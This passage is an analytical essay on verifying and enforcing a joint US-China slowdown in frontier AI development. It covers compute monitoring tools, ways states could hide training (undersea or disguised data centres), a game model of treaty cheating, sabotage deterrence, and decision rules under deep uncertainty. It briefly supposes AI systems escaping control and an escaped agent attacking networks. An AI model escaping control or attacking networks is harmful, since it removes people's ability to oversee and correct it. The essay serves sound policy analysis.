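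Chips are awkward to bargain with because China would keep them if the agreement collapsed, and would then need less time to catch up than before. Offering rented compute would be safer. Washington could license Chinese companies to use data centres in other countries as long as Beijing kept to a joint slowdown, and withdraw the licences if it did not. Chinese laboratories would get more computing power without the United States permanently giving up its advantage, though Beijing might not want to depend on machines that Washington could switch off.

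## Whether a joint slowdown can be verified and kept

Whatever Washington offered Beijing in return for a joint slowdown, each government would need to know whether the other was keeping its side. Otherwise, one could secretly continue while the other unknowingly slowed down alone.

### What an agreement has to detect

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks: making sure that nobody uses declared data centres for forbidden training, tracking new chips from the factory so that none disappear, and finding undeclared chips that a country already has. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country's declaration is both correct and complete. Completeness is usually harder to check, because inspectors have to find a hidden site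 before they can visit it.

Koopmanschap and Barten think existing methods could handle the declared data centres and the new chips. If inspectors can't tell what a data centre is doing, they can insist that it shut down. New chips are easy to track because few companies make them. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each item on the international list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

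Hidden chips are the main weakness in verifying a joint slowdown. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the total. Epoch attributes about 1.1 million of the untraced chips to China, enough for more than 500 clusters the size of the one DeepSeek used to train V3. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones.

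A determined government might hide a larger site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a country could train on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s under the sea, though repairs would be extremely difficult. A mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building would be easier to run.

Research that needs little compute is harder still to detect. If the computing needed for a given ability falls fourfold a year, in line with Amodei's estimate of costs, a project that needs 100,000 H100s today would need only 10,000 in about 20 months, and satellite images might no longer reveal it. They can't reveal work on better training methods at all. To detect that work, an agreement would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and records of where researchers work. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include inspections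 of data centres, but only two include monitoring of researchers' employment.

### Which tools are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware tools and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed. The table also includes inspections and evaluators, which depend more on people than on hardware.

| Tool | What it can reveal | Readiness in 2026 |
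|---|---|---|
| Declared compute, checked against cloud companies' records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Usable now, but misses chips that developers run themselves |
| Satellite images | Large undeclared data centres | Usable now above about 10 megawatts |
| Inspectors on site | Whether the chips match the declaration | Possible now if governments let them in |
| Audited clusters, where inspectors can check every job | Forbidden training | Possible now with constant inspection; automatic checks are still in development |
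| Power meters | Training disguised as other work | Usable now for rough checks; researchers are testing finer ones |
| Network taps | What data enters and leaves a cluster | Outline design |
| Chip-based reporting | How much computing each chip has done | No working prototype |
| Embedded evaluators | Research plans, new methods and staff concerns | Starting at Anthropic; untested between rival states |

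Chip-based reporting would be the most convenient tool, because each chip would keep its own record. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. If Amodei is right about how soon AI becomes dangerous, they would arrive too late for the first agreement.

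Power meters have improved faster. In April 2026 Ansari noted that nobody had systematically tested whether such monitoring could recognise disguised training. By October, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) had described a meter, separate from the chips, that detects the regular rhythm of training steps. It caught most long training runs within a day, even when the operator had disguised them as answering users' questions. It relies on the chips working in step, so it might miss training with a less regular rhythm.

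Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace verification tools that don't exist yet. But governments may be reluctant to use that access. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but no such inspection has ever taken place, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

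Embedded evaluators could notice progress that needs little compute because they would see the research. But a Chinese evaluator who understood Anthropic's work well enough to check it could also take its methods back to China. An agreement among American companies avoids this problem because the evaluators could report to the US government, which can also demand records and protect whistleblowers. Companies under the same law could therefore begin a joint slowdown with the tools available now, long before the United States and China could trust an agreement with each other.

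### Why an agreement has a clock

Detecting a violation helps only if the other side still has time to respond. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models this as a game between two countries that have paused capability research but continue safety research. Either can secretly resume capability research. In the scenario, a 24-month joint pause cuts the total risk of catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent if the first country to finish development then ends the danger. If both countries finish development, the pause cuts the risk only from 99 to 79 per cent.

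Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one cheats and is not caught, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6, so without monitoring both would cheat.

Suppose monitoring would uncover a cheat m times a month on average, and the other country has w months to respond. The cheat escapes detection for that long with probability e^(−mw). If the victim finds out in time, it resumes its own programme and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. Cheating does not pay if

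1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5, which means mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383.

Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m. Keeping the pause is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, which limits m to about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months.

When the follower cheats, w is the time it needs to catch up with the paused leader. If its secret programme starts when the pause does, w is 12 months. But both countries' compute keeps doubling every six months, so a programme that starts later needs less time to catch up.

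| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from keeping the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The catch-up time passes 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth, and the agreement fails even though the leader is still as far ahead as at the start.

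The minimum level of monitoring in this example makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a cheat still has a 68 per cent chance of succeeding. By the same formula, a government that wanted a 90 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time would have to spend about 5.2 at the start of the pause, more than three times what the pause is worth to it. A country that sees being overtaken as a threat to its survival might not accept an agreement that only makes cheating unprofitable on average.

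### What the dates depend on

Gan changes the assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Follower does as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes two months after a cheat comes to light | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
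| The time to respond to a cheating leader also shrinks | 12.4 |
| Follower gets 41% of its initial progress from diffusion, not 81% | 2.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader and gets nothing from diffusion | Never starts |

Shared safety research extends the agreement because it makes the pause safer. When Gan lowers the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent, the value of keeping the pause rises from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country is then less tempted to cheat and will pay more for monitoring. When monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until month 31.8. So little of the planned 36 months then remains that a country that cheated could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

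Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so the figures in months are not forecasts. The assumption about diffusion matters most for China. Parrack's figures suggest that Chinese laboratories do much more of their own research than the follower in Gan's main example. In Gan's game, an agreement with such a follower could barely start unless the monitoring cost fell. If it fell by half, even a follower with as much compute as the leader could join an agreement.

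The game also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In the underlying model, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the paused leader, but the leader would resume on schedule and still finish first. If only finishing first matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat, and the agreement could last longer.

Another assumption is that a country will resume its programme when it catches the other cheating. If a race is as dangerous as in Gan's scenario, the leader would rather keep waiting even after catching the follower cheating, and a follower that knew this would not fear discovery. The threat to resume becomes believable only after about six months of safety research has made a race more survivable. At the standard monitoring cost, the agreement then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. So the countries with the most to fear from a race may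 find an agreement hardest to enforce at the beginning.

In the game, monitoring never raises a false alarm, and its only drawback is the resources it uses. A real inspection could also expose military secrets or teach a rival how to build better models, so governments might refuse monitoring even if they could easily spare the resources.

In this model, the follower's catch-up time shrinks only because compute keeps growing, so it would stop shrinking if the agreement also stopped both countries from adding chips. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include limits on chip production. Such limits would be expensive for companies that want more chips to serve customers, but a long pause, such as the five years in Plan A, might require them. Even with such limits, better training methods could shorten the catch-up time.

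### Threatening sabotage

A country that is afraid to resume the race could threaten sabotage instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, argue that states will sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the others through AI. States might begin with covert cyberattacks on the rival's training runs and, if those failed, bomb its data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It needs no treaty, but it could help to enforce one. If one country cheated, sabotage would slow it down and give the other more time, without requiring the other to build dangerous AI itself.

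The most serious objection is that sabotage could start the kind of preventive war that opponents of racing fear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cautiously describe deterrence as "perhaps" a workable alternative to racing if states design it carefully. Governments could easily disagree about whether a training run was a bid for dominance, whereas everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its abilities are often wrong. They also warn that secret cyberattacks could lead a country into a confrontation without it knowing that its own systems were already compromised.

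Sabotage, like inspection, depends on finding the data centre, and without an agreement a government has no inspectors to help it look. The threat of sabotage also gives states a reason to hide or scatter their chips, since declaring a data centre makes it easier to target. This could undermine the openness that a joint slowdown requires. Sabotage makes most sense as a last resort against a large, visible project whose owner refuses to stop, and least sense against the small, secret projects that an agreement is most likely to miss.

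### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI as part of their September 2026 trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Officials had discussed alerts for incidents that threatened national security, Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

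On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them. The two governments had planned another round of the AI dialogue by the end of November, but neither seems to have reported holding one apart from the summit. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

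Chinese officials have sounded more interested in cooperation than Trump has. Beijing called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi, in Shenzhen, urged the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules. But neither government seems to have publicly offered to limit its own AI training or to admit the other's inspectors.

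The incident channel carries only what each government chooses to report, so it can't reveal cheating, but it could prevent a dangerous mistake. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked American networks, a prompt warning might persuade Washington that the attack was an accident. Exchanging test methods could do more for a later slowdown, since it would be a small step towards the shared safety research that extends the agreement in Gan's game. Both governments could begin that exchange without opening any data centres to inspectors.

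## Which worst case should decide

A developer deciding today whether to slow down can't wait to see whether the talks between Washington and Beijing succeed. It also has no reliable estimate of its own chance of causing a catastrophe, let alone a rival's. Decision theorists call this deep uncertainty: people can list the possibilities but have no sound basis for saying how likely each one is. It is also called "ambiguity" or "Knightian uncertainty", as Dominitz and Manski explain in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

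### Choosing without probabilities

The maxmin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in 1950, picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Leonard Savage thought this too pessimistic and suggested minimax regret a year later. An option's regret is how much worse it does than the best available option would have done in the same circumstances. Savage's rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

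People who make the rival argument often call victory by a careless developer "the worst case" and conclude that a cautious person should try hardest to prevent it. The plain maxmin rule doesn't support them. If the careful developer proceeds, humanity might still die out, because its own system could escape control or the rival could win anyway. If it slows down, humanity might die out in the same two ways. The worst outcome is identical, so the rule ranks the options equally. They also tie for someone who thinks permanent tyranny is worse than extinction, since a tyrant could win the race in either case. Anyone who prefers one option must believe that it makes a catastrophe less likely. Calling the careless rival the worst case hides that belief, which needs evidence.

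A later version of the rule allows for partial beliefs about likelihood. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from a well-known puzzle about two urns, each holding 100 balls that are red or black. Urn A has 50 of each, and the mix in urn B is unknown. Offered $100 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball, people prefer to bet on urn A, whichever colour they have to guess. No single probability for urn B explains this, because if black were less than 50 per cent likely there, red would be more than 50 per cent likely, and urn B would be the better bet for red.

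Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people consider a set of probabilities and judge each bet by its lowest expected value. If urn B might hold from 30 to 70 black balls, the lowest expected value of a bet on either colour is $30, compared with $50 for urn A. When the only question is whether a catastrophe happens, their rule picks the option with the lowest total risk under its least favourable probabilities.

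### A range for each risk

In the main break-even example, slowing down cuts the careful developer's chance of arriving first from 70 to 50 per cent and halves its own risk from c to 0.5c. The rival's risk is r. The total risk is 0.7c + 0.3r if the careful developer proceeds and 0.25c + 0.5r if it slows down, so slowing down backfires when r is more than 2.25 times c.

Suppose all anyone knows is that c is between 5 and 30 per cent and r is between 5 per cent and some upper limit.

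| Upper limit of rival's risk | Worst total risk if it proceeds | Worst total risk if it slows | Largest regret if it proceeds | Largest regret if it slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 33% | 27.5% | 12.5 points | 5.75 points |
| 70% | 42% | 42.5% | 12.5 points | 11.75 points |
| 80% | 45% | 47.5% | 12.5 points | 13.75 points |

Both rules favour slowing down when the rival's limit is 40 per cent and proceeding when it is 80 per cent, but they disagree at 70 per cent. Maxmin depends only on the case where both developers are as dangerous as they could be, so it switches to proceeding once the rival's limit passes 67.5 per cent (2.25 times 30).

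Minimax regret also considers the cases in which the developer would most regret each choice. It would most regret proceeding if its own risk turned out to be 30 per cent and the rival's only 5, and slowing down if its own risk turned out to be 5 per cent and the rival's was at the upper limit. Under this rule, the switch comes at 73.75 per cent.

Under either rule, the developer can also consider a slowdown milder than the full one. Suppose this would leave it with a 60 per cent chance of arriving first and cut its own risk by a quarter. With the rival's limit at 70 per cent, the worst total risk is then 41.5 per cent and the largest regret is 5.75 points, so the milder slowdown does better than full speed or the full slowdown under both rules. When the ranges are this wide, it limits the harm from a large error in either direction.

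Climate economists have a similar problem, because they disagree about which models to trust. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) ranks policies by their largest regret across 100 model structures. A review of such methods, *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), describes maxmin decisions as often too conservative. In the AI dispute, it isn't even clear whether slowing down or continuing is the conservative choice.

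### When alignment is equally hard for everyone

The two risks vary independently in the table, so it includes cases in which the careful developer's system is very dangerous and the rival's is nearly safe. Such cases are hard to believe if the main danger is loss of control. Both developers would be building similar systems with similar methods, and if alignment turns out to be hard, it will be hard for both.

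Suppose instead that the rival is always k times as dangerous as the careful developer. Slowing down then changes the total risk by

0.5kc + 0.25c − (0.3kc + 0.7c) = c(0.2k − 0.45).

Whether this is positive depends only on k, and the threshold is 2.25 whether c is 5 or 30 per cent. If the rival is twice as dangerous, slowing down is better at every level of c, so it is the best choice under maxmin, minimax regret and expected value. If the rival is three times as dangerous, proceeding is the best choice under all three. Dominitz and Manski note that almost all researchers agree on rejecting an option that does worse than another in every possible case.

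People who disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe could therefore agree about whether one developer should slow down. They would need to settle how much more careless the rival is and how much of its lead the developer would lose by slowing down. If the careful developer's chance of arriving first fell only to 60 per cent, and its own risk were still halved, the rival would have to be four times as dangerous for slowing to backfire.

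The evidence on rival developers doesn't establish the ratio precisely either. If it could be anything from 1 to 3, maxmin favours proceeding because 3 is above the threshold, while minimax regret favours slowing down because the midpoint, 2, is below it.

Suppose the careful developer and its rival are equally likely to lose control, with probability c, but there is an extra probability d that the rival would use a system it did control to dominate everyone else. Slowing down then backfires when d is more than 1.25 times c. That threshold is 6.25 per cent if c is 5 per cent, and 37.5 per cent if c is 30 per cent. So the difficulty of alignment does matter to someone who mainly fears Beijing, and the harder alignment is, the stronger the case for slowing down.

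### What the extra time would buy

Most of these figures assume that the extra time would halve the careful developer's risk.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator could promise without knowing how productive safety research is. The regulator promises that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling of roughly 1 per cent, and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late. The delay is limited to 12 months because a rival could catch up in that time. A promise counts as a guarantee only if it would hold at every level of productivity the regulator can't rule out.

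Without any safety research, the final model in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. That would take about 17 months at the productivity Gan assumes if all compute went to safety. Development can last at most 30 months, with 18 at full speed and 12 of delay, so both promises can hold only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes.

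That is the minimum for any policy, since it leaves no compute for development. A workable plan, in which the developer first does only safety research and then develops at the usual pace, needs productivity up to 21 per cent higher than the minimum. At that level, the plan would leave an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed.

Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research. A regulator who can't rule out productivity below Gan's minimum has to give up one of the promises, and either accept more danger or risk losing the lead. The model also leaves out any catastrophe the rival might cause, so the 8 per cent is not the world's total risk.

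### The value of finding out

A developer that can't estimate the risks today may have better estimates in a few months, so restraint has option value if it keeps a later choice open. A company that has not yet built a dangerous system can still decide not to, but nobody can recall published weights or count on regaining control of a system that has escaped.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning about a technology by doing, as people scale it up, from learning by waiting, as time reveals its effects. Learning by doing is risky because in their model nobody can scale the technology back down. A speed limit that changes as evidence arrives gives the best worst-case result for a regulator who doesn't know what a company will learn or how much harm to others the company would ignore. The regulator is no worse off if the company goes slower than the limit.

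Their model has only one company. If there is a rival, waiting also uses up the company's lead, and that loss may be hard to reverse too, especially after a long pause.

Another invented example shows how to weigh the two. The careful developer's risk is 10 per cent, and the rival's is either 10 or 40 per cent. Waiting briefly would reveal which, but would lower the careful developer's chance of arriving first by 5 percentage points. The developer could then slow down if the rival was safe enough, or proceed if the rival wasn't.

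| | Total risk if rival's risk is 10% | Total risk if rival's risk is 40% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed now | 10% | 19% | 2.5 points |
| Slow down now | 7.5% | 22.5% | 3.5 points |
| Wait, then choose | 7.75% | 20.5% | 1.5 points |

Under minimax regret, the developer should wait to find out which case is true, even if that lowers its chance of arriving first by up to 8.3 percentage points. Under maxmin, it should proceed at once, because the choice depends only on the case with the dangerous rival, where waiting loses ground and the answer makes no difference. A rule based only on the worst case can therefore treat learning which case is true as worthless.

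Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, likewise argues that when tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, the developer needs a policy for responding to the results more than a fixed launch date. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause before full deployment, often for months or a few years, while researchers study the system itself. His model assumes that the decision-maker controls when superintelligence arrives. If a rival were 6 to 12 months behind, the longer of these pauses would outlast the developer's lead. Bostrom warns that a pause may shift work towards "less scrupulous actors or less cooperative states".

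Other economic studies of AI and catastrophe have the same limitation. Bostrom summarises a 2024 model by Charles Jones in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite 2024 work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman on regulating a technology while society learns about it by waiting. These studies are about the best pace for society as a whole, so any slowdown in them happens everywhere. They therefore support a joint slowdown more than a unilateral one.

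### The worst imaginable rival

If a developer may assume any rival it likes, a worst-case rule can justify almost any speed. In the example with separate ranges, if the developer can't rule out a rival that is certain to cause a catastrophe, maxmin favours proceeding as long as the upper limit of the developer's own risk is below 44 per cent. It would therefore favour proceeding even for a company that admitted its system might have a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

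Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows how this reasoning affects the people who worry most. Two players race to deploy a powerful AI, and if the winner's system fails, the disaster ruins both. When one player takes the whole prize, its gain from deploying first instead of letting the other do so is

pV − I + D(p − q).

V is the value of a safe system, I is the cost of deploying it and D is the loss from ruin. The player thinks its own system would be safe with probability p and the rival's with probability q. If p and q are equal, D drops out, so even the risk of an enormous disaster gives neither player a reason to let the other go first. If the player thinks itself safer, the last term, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", grows with D. If D were 1,000 times I, a player that thought itself safer by just over a tenth of a percentage point would want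 to deploy first even if the system had no commercial value.

Sharing the prize would not remove this motive, because the last term doesn't contain V. Two companies can also each believe they are the safer one. Under the formula, both then have a reason to hurry, even though at least one of them is wrong.

Tan's result depends on the harsh assumption that someone deploys at that moment whatever the player does, so waiting adds no safety and guarantees that the rival wins. In the break-even example, by contrast, a developer that slows down becomes safer and may still arrive first.

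Maxmin can also be abused in the other direction. Someone who insists that the careful developer's risk of causing a catastrophe could be 100 per cent can use it to justify slowing down against any rival, because the rival's risk would have to reach an impossible 225 per cent to reverse the choice. Dominitz and Manski point out that the choice can change markedly depending on which possibilities a decision-maker admits. They criticise people who leave out credible possibilities and people who ignore credible evidence so as to keep every possibility in.

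To use a worst-case rule honestly, a developer has to set the range of risk estimates for itself and for its rival by the same standard. If it counts an unexplained incident at the rival as a sign of high risk, it should count its own incidents the same way. If it assumes that a secretive company may be hiding the worst, it should ask what outsiders could reasonably assume about its own unpublished models. Evaluators with equal access to both companies would be better placed to set the ranges than either company, since each gains from making the other look dangerous.
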